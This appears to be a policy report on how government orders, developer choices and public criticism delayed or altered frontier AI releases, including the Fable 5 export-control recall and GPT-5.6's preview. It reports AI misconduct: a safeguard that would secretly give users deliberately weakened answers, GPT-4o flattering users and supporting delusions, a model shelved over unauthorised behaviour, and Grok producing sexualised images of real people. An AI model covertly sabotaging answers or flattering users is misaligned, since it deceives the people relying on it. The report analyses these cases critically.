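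A source close to Anthropic disputed almost all of this. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. An official claimed that Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source replied that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. These claims come from anonymous people with an interest in the dispute, and no public evidence settles them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both sides could be describing that refusal, which might seem reasonable to a company that had seen no evidence and reckless to officials who believed a dangerous model was in public hands.

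Anthropic's public statements gave officials some reason for their fear. The company had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous for broad release. It then sold a product built on a Mythos model to a very large public and relied on safeguards to keep users from the dangerous capabilities. Given those earlier warnings, an official would have reason to fear a hole in the safeguards like the one reported. Officials also had little time, because if the hole had been real, attackers would have had access for each day spent discussing it.

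The decision got little outside scrutiny before it took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). In a review, other agencies, including some that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, might have questioned how much the Amazon report proved.

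When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach prohibited users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). His use of "now" suggests that the new safeguards had persuaded him. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets offered another explanation, that industry criticism and fear of foreign competition changed the government's mind.

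Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended:

- to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests
- to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
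- to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

The first is the most likely to affect future launch dates, but it doesn't specify a number of days or give the government a veto. Anthropic acknowledged that the list combined existing work with new proposals, so not all of it resulted from the directive. The Next Web reports that Lutnick described the terms as an agreement to detect and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Its writer interpreted them as conditions for getting back online.

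### An untested legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described extending such controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the restriction's legal basis was doubtful. One provision that Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but he applied the restriction to every foreign national. The department can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but using Fable 5 may not count as a release, because users receive answers and never see the model's weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential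 access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply is that access to a model might amount to slowly releasing its technology through distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay finds the argument weak because the rules exclude ordinary compiled software from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

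Anthropic complied at once, under threat of criminal penalties, but called the directive a misunderstanding. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to rule on its legality. The recall therefore stayed in effect for 19 days without anyone having to show that it was lawful. A developer planning its next release has to consider that officials could do this again.

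### The preview of GPT-5.6

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the action against Anthropic. Altman spoke to Lutnick about the model on 24 June. Two days later, OpenAI released it only to selected partners.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities and, "at their request", was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and the strongest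 path to wider availability within weeks.

Altman's memo to his staff described tighter government control than OpenAI's public statement did. Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, that access would begin with 20 partners, and that Altman described the government as approving access "customer by customer". The public statement described OpenAI only as telling officials who the customers were. Altman had reason to speak more freely to his staff, but the memo is known only through leaks, whereas OpenAI stands behind its public statement.

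CAISI continued testing the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI announced the public launch that night. A White House official disputed that description, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that timing was entirely up to the companies. This matches the executive order. But OpenAI disliked the process and still waited until the testing was over, which suggests it did not feel free to ignore the request. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

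It is uncertain how many of those 13 days the government caused. OpenAI has not publicly given an earlier planned date. Its announcement mentioned the government's request but also gave the company's own reasons for a phased release: GPT-5.6 was a large step up in capability, and tests can't cover every way people might misuse a model. OpenAI might have run a preview anyway, perhaps a shorter one with more partners. Given its complaint about the process, it probably would not have chosen the same terms on its own.

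Apart from the release date, the clearest change was in who had access. There is little sign that the government's testing altered the model or its safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published at the public launch, OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and describes an option to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. But OpenAI had already announced its strongest safeguards on 26 June. The announcement and the system card both cite more than 700,000 hours of computing for automated attacks on the safeguards, so that work seems to have preceded the preview. OpenAI planned to use partners' feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks. If it did, the preview may have made the safeguards less intrusive, though officials had requested it for a different purpose.

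As a side effect, the staged launch gave outsiders almost two weeks to read about the model's risks before everyone could use it, because OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June. Outsiders get no such time when a developer publishes a card on the day of a general launch.

### How the two cases compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | Request; no penalty announced |
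| Stage | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Notice | Under five hours from letter to shutdown | At least two weeks of talks before the preview |
| Evidence shown | Verbal evidence of one jailbreak, according to Anthropic | No specific fault alleged in public |
| Who lost access | All users, then all but approved Mythos 5 users | Everyone except selected partners |
| Days lost | 19 for Fable 5; 14 for approved Mythos 5 users | Up to 13 from the start of the preview |
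| Change to safeguards | New classifier, with more false alarms | None clearly due to the government |
| Conditions left behind | Four public commitments | None announced; OpenAI was helping design a process for later models |

The two interventions differed much more in legal force than in length. A government request delayed GPT-5.6 by nearly two weeks, and a legal order made Fable 5 unavailable for less than three. Losing Fable 5 was more disruptive than waiting for GPT-5.6, though. Anthropic's customers may already have built Fable 5 into their work when it became unavailable on a Friday night, while OpenAI's customers were waiting for a new model and could keep using GPT-5.5.

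The cause is also clearer in Anthropic's case because Fable 5 was already on sale, and its customers would almost certainly have kept access to it without the directive.

Export controls may have influenced OpenAI as well. It agreed to the preview two weeks after officials used them against a developer that had disappointed them, and it had good reason to avoid a similar letter. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI's talks with the administration began before 12 June, so fear of a letter can't explain why they started, though it may help explain the outcome.

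These two cases show that the US government can remove a model within hours and can stagger a launch by asking, but not how often it does so. People noticed them because something went wrong or someone leaked a memo, while a review that changes nothing attracts little attention. For example, Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, with no reported dispute. Both June cases also involved the same administration and the same kind of risk, and happened in a month when officials had no settled procedure. Neither case shows whether the restrictions made anyone safer, because nobody knows what attacks they prevented or which flaws defenders would have fixed with access to the models.

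### Discretion and security

Critics objected most strongly to the lack of any known standard. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model immune. The administration did not apply such a standard to GPT-5.6, which suggests that the prediction was too gloomy but also means that developers still don't know what the standard is. Axios described the June order as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* said that Lutnick's partial retreat on 26 June did little to answer the deeper questions.

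Because the government kept its reasons secret, it is also hard to rule out bad ones. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and some people saw the directive as further punishment. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the administration, couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare" against one company or extreme caution about security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). OpenAI's gentler treatment is consistent with punishment of Anthropic, but it could also reflect timing, since officials could discuss GPT-5.6 before its launch and learned of the Fable 5 bypass only when that model was already in public use. If the government's reasons were good, publishing them would have helped it as much as the company.

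Those who put security first can reply that a detailed account of a jailbreak helps other people repeat it, and that a public benchmark lets developers train a model to score just below the threshold. Officials may also know which foreign groups are trying to use a model but be unable to reveal how they know. These are good reasons for keeping details from the public, but weaker reasons for keeping them from the developer, which already holds the model and has to repair the fault.

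Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release until a government believed it. But if officials punish such candour, other developers may describe dangerous capabilities less frankly in their system cards.

The measure was also a poor fit for the stated threat. Because it was based on nationality, it excluded British security teams and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, but an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 if the company had been able to check passports. Ball pointed out that the administration also wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China at the time. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the directive to drive Chinese-born researchers home and make investors doubt that American AI companies were safe investments.

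Lutnick's letter of 26 June was easier to defend. It restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations but not yet for the public, which is close to the head start for defenders that Landolt and colleagues favoured in their economic model. OpenAI's preview was similarly restricted. In both cases the benefit depends on whether the chosen organisations have software to repair, and officials published no criteria for choosing them.

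### Bills that would set a deadline

On the day of the directive, Anthropic repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Members of Congress have proposed more than one version of such a process.

The American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a model, with one extension. If officials missed their deadline, the developer could release the model. Developers would have to wait for the review, but its limited length would let them plan launches around the latest possible date. The rule would also make the government bear the consequences of slow work, which OpenAI bore while it waited in June. GPT-5.6's preview lasted 13 days, well within the initial 30-day period.

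Under release by default, if an understaffed agency ran late, the model could be released even if the unfinished tests looked worrying. The FDA's deadlines do not have this weakness. A developer might also gain by answering the reviewers' questions slowly, unless the review period paused until it answered. The bill would work best if the agency had enough testers to finish most reviews in the first period and could keep the extension for difficult cases.

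A Senate draft would allow the government to block releases. This would cover cases where reviewers examine a model on time and find it dangerous, which a deadline alone can't resolve. The draft's effect on ordinary launches would depend on the standard of proof, whether officials had to show the developer their evidence, and how quickly a court could hear an appeal. Without limits on these points, Congress would give a firmer legal basis to the kind of discretion Lutnick used in June.

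A review before launch might have helped little with Fable 5. American and British testers had already attacked its safeguards, and the bypass that alarmed the government became known only after release. Such problems require a recall power with its own rules, such as the FRONTIER Act's, which requires a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". Lutnick could not have met that test on 12 June if Anthropic described the Amazon report accurately. He might have met it if the officials' version was right, but he would have had to make the finding first.

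## Delays and limits that developers announced themselves

According to the public record, named officials asked for the change in both June cases. Developers have also held models back without any publicly known request of this kind. These latter cases provide a rough comparison. If developers often wait for weeks by choice, the government may be less responsible than it seems for a delay of similar length under its pressure.

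The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI said people might use it to produce misleading news, spam or abuse, so it first published only a small version, then larger ones in May and August. The full model followed on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. No law or agency required the wait. By then, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two graduate students had already published a model of similar size. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Defenders thought staged release was useful practice for models that really would be dangerous.

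### Six cases from 2026

| Case | Planned date | What happened | Stated reason | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None published | Selected organisations only, from April | Too dangerous for broad release | Safeguards fit for public use |
| GPT-6 Astra | None published | First customers on 3 September | "Critical" hacking ability | Stronger safeguards |
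| GPT-6.1 Astra | October | Release shelved | Unauthorised behaviour | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Restricted access at first | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | November | January at the earliest | Security and alignment | Satisfactory progress by January |
| Anthropic's general releases | None published | Paused | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Better classifiers |

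Mythos Preview has no planned public release date from which to measure a delay. About two months after the preview began, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which it built on a newer Mythos model with stronger safeguards. The best-documented outside pressure during the preview came from EU officials who lobbied for access, so Anthropic's own judgement is the most likely cause of the restriction.

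OpenAI's policy explains much of Astra's delay, because it required stronger safeguards once the model reached the Critical level. In August the company also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. That run was for later versions of Astra, so the pause did not necessarily delay the September launch by two weeks. Officials had consulted OpenAI on the draft federal testing framework in early August, but no request to postpone Astra is public. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got the model only after launch.

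OpenAI had intended to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. KTVU reports that the company halted the rollout on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, so the known pressure was internal. According to KTVU, OpenAI also spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

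Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, according to 9to5Google. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models rolled out between mid-October and 18 November. If Argon was one of them, the restricted stage may have lasted only about two weeks, which is normal for a staged launch. Google had signed the White House accord on 29 September, but the accord sets no conditions for releasing a model.

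### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Amodei described several delays in one essay, and they affect different stages of a model's life.

- **Training.** Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.
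- **General release.** The company paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.
- **Internal use.** It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Research use.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve later models. Safety research is exempt.

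The six weeks apply only to training, so CoinGape wrongly reported that Anthropic would release its next model in January 2027. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the release pause delayed some launches, but Amodei did not name them or say how late they would be.

It is also unclear from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) when the release pause began. The essay describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as Anthropic's newest released model and dates its system card to 9 November. Either the pause began after that or it did not cover Mythos 5.2, perhaps because Anthropic has limited Mythos models to selected partners.

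The training delay comes with more detail that outsiders might one day be able to check. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is using the time to set up computing systems that better protect model weights and to move technical staff to safety work. More than 100 people are moving, including several senior leaders of capability research, on top of dozens who moved earlier. If those transfers happen, Anthropic will give up the work those people would otherwise have done, even if it would not have started training any sooner.

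#### The outside review before the delay

METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models, had been studying Anthropic shortly before the announcement. It received about 11 weeks of internal data, covering mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR took no payment, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

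METR published that estimate on 5 November. The same day, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, promised "new steps" on safety and security within weeks, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The training delay could have been one of those steps.

METR's influence is hard to establish. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, before the review was finished, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The estimate also concerned the speed of research, while Anthropic said it was waiting because of the security of its weights and the quality of alignment. METR may have given the company a reason to act sooner, or it may have confirmed what managers already believed.

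#### Whether Anthropic's policy required the delay

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this finding on the models it expected to build and on its overall progress. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said that model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card's statement concerns a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

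Meeting a threshold might have obliged Anthropic to improve its security before further training, but nobody has established that it did. Amodei makes the delay sound like a new choice, writing in the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) that the company "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it had at the time. If an existing rule had required the delay, he would more likely have cited it.

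The decision came at least six days before the essay. An Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned delays to pretraining on 24 November, in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

### Pressure without an order

Outsiders can affect a release without asking for anything, most clearly when the victim of a security incident is someone other than the developer. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced in July that its own system was responsible. OpenAI could not keep the problem private once Hugging Face had found it, and the August pause followed within a month.

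Incidents can also influence competitors. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that the Hugging Face attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slowdown in September. He later said that no incident caused the training delay. The two statements are compatible, because an attack by a rival's model can lead a company to raise its general standards without causing any particular decision.

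The pause in general releases is more directly linked to a government. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a bypass of its classifiers, so the company had good reason to strengthen them before launching a more capable model. Amodei explained the pause differently, saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He may have reached that view for safety reasons alone, but Anthropic now also had commercial reasons to hold it.

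Developers may also announce delays and limits because they expect legislation. Johnson describes the November midterm elections as shaped partly by a voter backlash against AI, and reports that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also notes growing calls for restrictions on AI development. A developer that adopts a rule early can show that it is workable and may get more say in the final law. Amodei openly used the delay to argue for legislation, which fits that motive.

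A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety is often discussed, noticed that the training delay would end at about the time the new Congress met. This is weak evidence that the date was significant, because any six-week delay starting in late November would end in early January.

An investigation can make a company cautious even before investigators reach a conclusion, since a bad launch would give them new evidence. Reporters' inquiries have led Google to disclose problems, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited an investigation as a reason for the delays discussed here. Fear of lawsuits could also make companies cautious. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed fears about unreleased models as a distraction but said developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models caused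 damage.

SB 53 also turns a company's promises into legal requirements by making its published framework binding. OpenAI would have risked a penalty if it had launched Astra without safeguards its framework required. The penalty is small, so OpenAI probably had more to fear from a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

This mechanism depends on which promises a company puts in the binding document. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He takes this as a sign that developers will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic may have had a less cynical reason, since a company may want its own policy to promise more than it is willing to be sued over. Either way, a promise made only in the main policy may not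 bind the company under SB 53.

Employees are harder to classify because they work inside the company but can take their concerns outside it. Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, that many employees there doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI told her it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Staff concerns could therefore explain several of these delays without any pressure from a government or customer.

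### Technical, financial and political explanations

#### Technical trouble and computing capacity

Another LessWrong commenter suspected that Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the announcement would describe a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders could check this against records of Anthropic's chip use from November to January, but the company has not published any. A different commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this prominent.

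A delay can have both a technical and a safety explanation, as when classifiers fail to catch enough misuse. The two explanations differ when a model performs poorly or has not finished training, because the developer would have to wait even if it did not care about safety. Mills describes unreleased models that were much more capable than the public ones, so weak performance is an unlikely reason for withholding them.

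A shortage of computing power could plausibly lead a developer to restrict a model, because serving a large model to everyone takes many chips. A shortage is a weaker explanation for the delay in training. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, and that it must pay regardless of how the business performs. Leaving chips idle would therefore save it little. Anthropic could still use them to serve customers or improve existing models, so the delay may set it back by less than six weeks of work.

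A withheld model can still be valuable inside the company. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Pausing general release protects the public from misuse by customers but does little to prevent theft of the model or harmful behaviour during internal use.

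#### Marketing

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. They rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Presenting a product as almost too powerful to sell may impress investors as well as regulators. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had already taken Amodei's September essay as marketing for the share sale.

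A one-day rise in the share price is poor evidence of motive, because other news moves share prices and Anthropic could not have known how investors would react to a delay. Waiting also threatens its income, since models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in its most recently reported quarter. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar limits. Marketing may help explain why Anthropic publicised the delay, but it is a weaker explanation for why it would accept one.

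#### Rules that would burden rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's proposals would let established developers write the rules and shut out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. In September, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* similarly accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts such charges.

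The proposals would burden Anthropic too. Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, while Anthropic has so far set itself a wait of 14 days. A rule for all developers would make Anthropic wait longer but would also stop competitors from gaining ground in the meantime, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The rule could still make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier, so Le Pogam's concern deserves an answer even if Amodei is sincere.

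The same reasoning helps explain why the unilateral steps were modest. thezvi took Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. Anthropic then delayed training by at least six weeks. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which made waiting less risky, although Google was still releasing new Gemini models.

### How much credit outsiders deserve

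| Case | Known outside involvement beforehand | Did the developer's policy require it? | Outside pressure as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Partners as early users | Not established | Unlikely |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hugging Face intrusion; talks on federal testing | Yes, for the safeguards | Probably contributed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None known to concern this model | Not established | Possible |
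| Gemini 4 Argon | None known | Not established | Too little evidence |
| Anthropic's training delay | METR's review | Not established | Possible |
| Anthropic's release pause | Commerce Department's action in June | Not established | Probably contributed |

None of the six cases can be attributed to a specific outside demand with high confidence. Outside pressure probably contributed to two of them, Astra's delay and Anthropic's pause in general releases (moderate confidence). For Astra, the strongest evidence is the order of events after the Hugging Face attack. For Anthropic, it is the close match between the fault that led to Fable 5's withdrawal and the one the company now wants to fix. Without the pressure, both developers might still have done much the same, but later or for less time.

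Some delays that developers chose were longer than those that officials caused. GPT-2's full release took almost nine months and Anthropic's training delay will last at least six weeks, while the June interventions caused delays of 13 and 19 days. These figures measure different things, and developers are more likely to announce delays that make them look responsible, so the comparison can't show which kind is usually longer. But a delay of several weeks isn't by itself evidence that an outsider caused it.

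## Releases changed after public criticism

Most people learn the details of a new model on the day of its release, when it is too late to affect the date. Their criticism can still change the model's safeguards, who has access to it, or which older models stay available. Developers have sometimes made such changes within days, without any legal demand, but they have not acted on other criticism.

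### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. A paragraph on page 13 described a safeguard against people using the model to build rival frontier models, for example by designing AI chips or the software that trains large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the original wording, under which Fable 5 would answer such requests less effectively without telling the user. By contrast, its safeguards against hacking and biological misuse openly passed blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Under the page 13 safeguard, Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal values as it worked, or applying a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer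 than 0.1% of organisations.

A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quoted the paragraph in a thread titled *System Card* 52 minutes after someone posted the link. Willison spread it further the next day and credited another writer, Jonathon Ready, with finding it. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the policy would hinder people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

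Anthropic gave in to the criticism late on Wednesday evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes the replacement policy. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests, and a notice tells the user that it has done so. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have another model answer instead.

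Some reports confused the two versions of the safeguard. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the original as a silent switch to a less capable model, although the card had expressly ruled that out. The difference matters to users because an answer from Opus 4.8 is that model's best attempt, whereas the original safeguard could have given a researcher a deliberately weakened answer that looked like Fable 5's best.

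Public criticism almost certainly caused the change, though the critics had no legal power over the company. Anthropic had chosen the hidden version and described it in a finished document, then reversed the decision by the following evening without citing a new test result or an official's request.

Anthropic's explanation also links the safeguard to the release date. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false alarms. If critics had seen the card a month earlier, Anthropic might have had to choose between a later launch and a cruder safeguard. They saw it only after the launch, so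 the release date stood and users got the cruder safeguard, with a warning to expect more false alarms.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, although Willison would have preferred to see it dropped. The company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms of service already banned using the model to create competing AI systems, and that the safeguard stopped foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead in chips and software. Two days after the reversal, the Commerce Department's directive took the whole model offline because of a different problem.

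### GPT-4o withdrawn, then restored

Users can also find faults without a safety document. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. After widespread complaints, including reports that the model had supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025), OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to The Decoder (2025), free users had the previous version back by the next morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

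OpenAI blamed the model's training, which had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off" before launch. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it in trials comparing it with the existing version. The company thus had a warning before launch but took more notice of it only afterward.

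The criticism also affected how OpenAI explained the problem and how it planned to test later models. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin", and OpenAI published a much fuller one within days. OpenAI also decided to test for personality problems as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). Marketing AI Institute reports that OpenAI pledged to block future launches of models that flatter users excessively. If OpenAI keeps that pledge, complaints about one model could delay another by adding a test that it must pass before release. No known launch has yet been delayed for this reason.

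Three months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from consumer ChatGPT accounts as they received the new one. Willison (2025) noted that there was no notice period. Users objected, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one Reddit complaint, from a user who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, drew 10,000 upvotes. Altman promised on 8 August to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user had it again by default. He admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much some features of GPT-4o mattered to people, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Some customers were also cancelling their subscriptions, which probably influenced the decision (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription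 Cancellations*).

GPT-5 stayed available throughout. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI promised to show users which model was answering them and to give "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again. It has kept the second promise unevenly. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later, and it did so despite renewed protests. In May, OpenAI (2026) gave users of its o3 model 90 days' notice and users of GPT-4.5 about 30 days.

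In April people complained that ChatGPT was too agreeable, but in August people missed the warmth of GPT-4o, and OpenAI promised to give GPT-5 a warmer tone as well. These may have been different people, and OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version of GPT-4o. Still, public pressure doesn't always favour more caution, because developers respond to what their users dislike, and some users dislike safeguards.

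### Grok's image limits

Critics and regulators pressed xAI over its chatbot, Grok, at the same time, which makes it harder to tell which group prompted the change. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly undressed, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The company restricted the feature in two steps:

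- On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. By then the outcry had lasted more than a week, India's technology ministry had demanded action and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok.
- On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such images wherever they were illegal. Since the first step, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation.

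The first step did little for victims, because paying users could still make the images and others could still use Grok's separate app. The second step addressed the complaint itself, but came only after two countries had cut off access. California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of the second step and sent xAI a formal demand to stop two days later, so the demand could not have prompted either step.

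Public outcry probably started this process, because the regulators were reacting to images that users and journalists had already exposed. Outcry alone probably would not have produced the second step. xAI had chosen to charge for the feature instead of withdrawing it, and it tightened the rules once it risked losing access to whole countries. The women in the photographs also had less influence over xAI than ChatGPT's subscribers had over OpenAI. Even if they closed their X accounts, other people could still upload their pictures.

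### When criticism changes nothing

Looking only at famous reversals makes public pressure seem more powerful than it is, because reporters write more about companies that back down than about those that don't. OpenAI kept to its decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 despite criticism in the press. Google did publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after similar complaints, but late.

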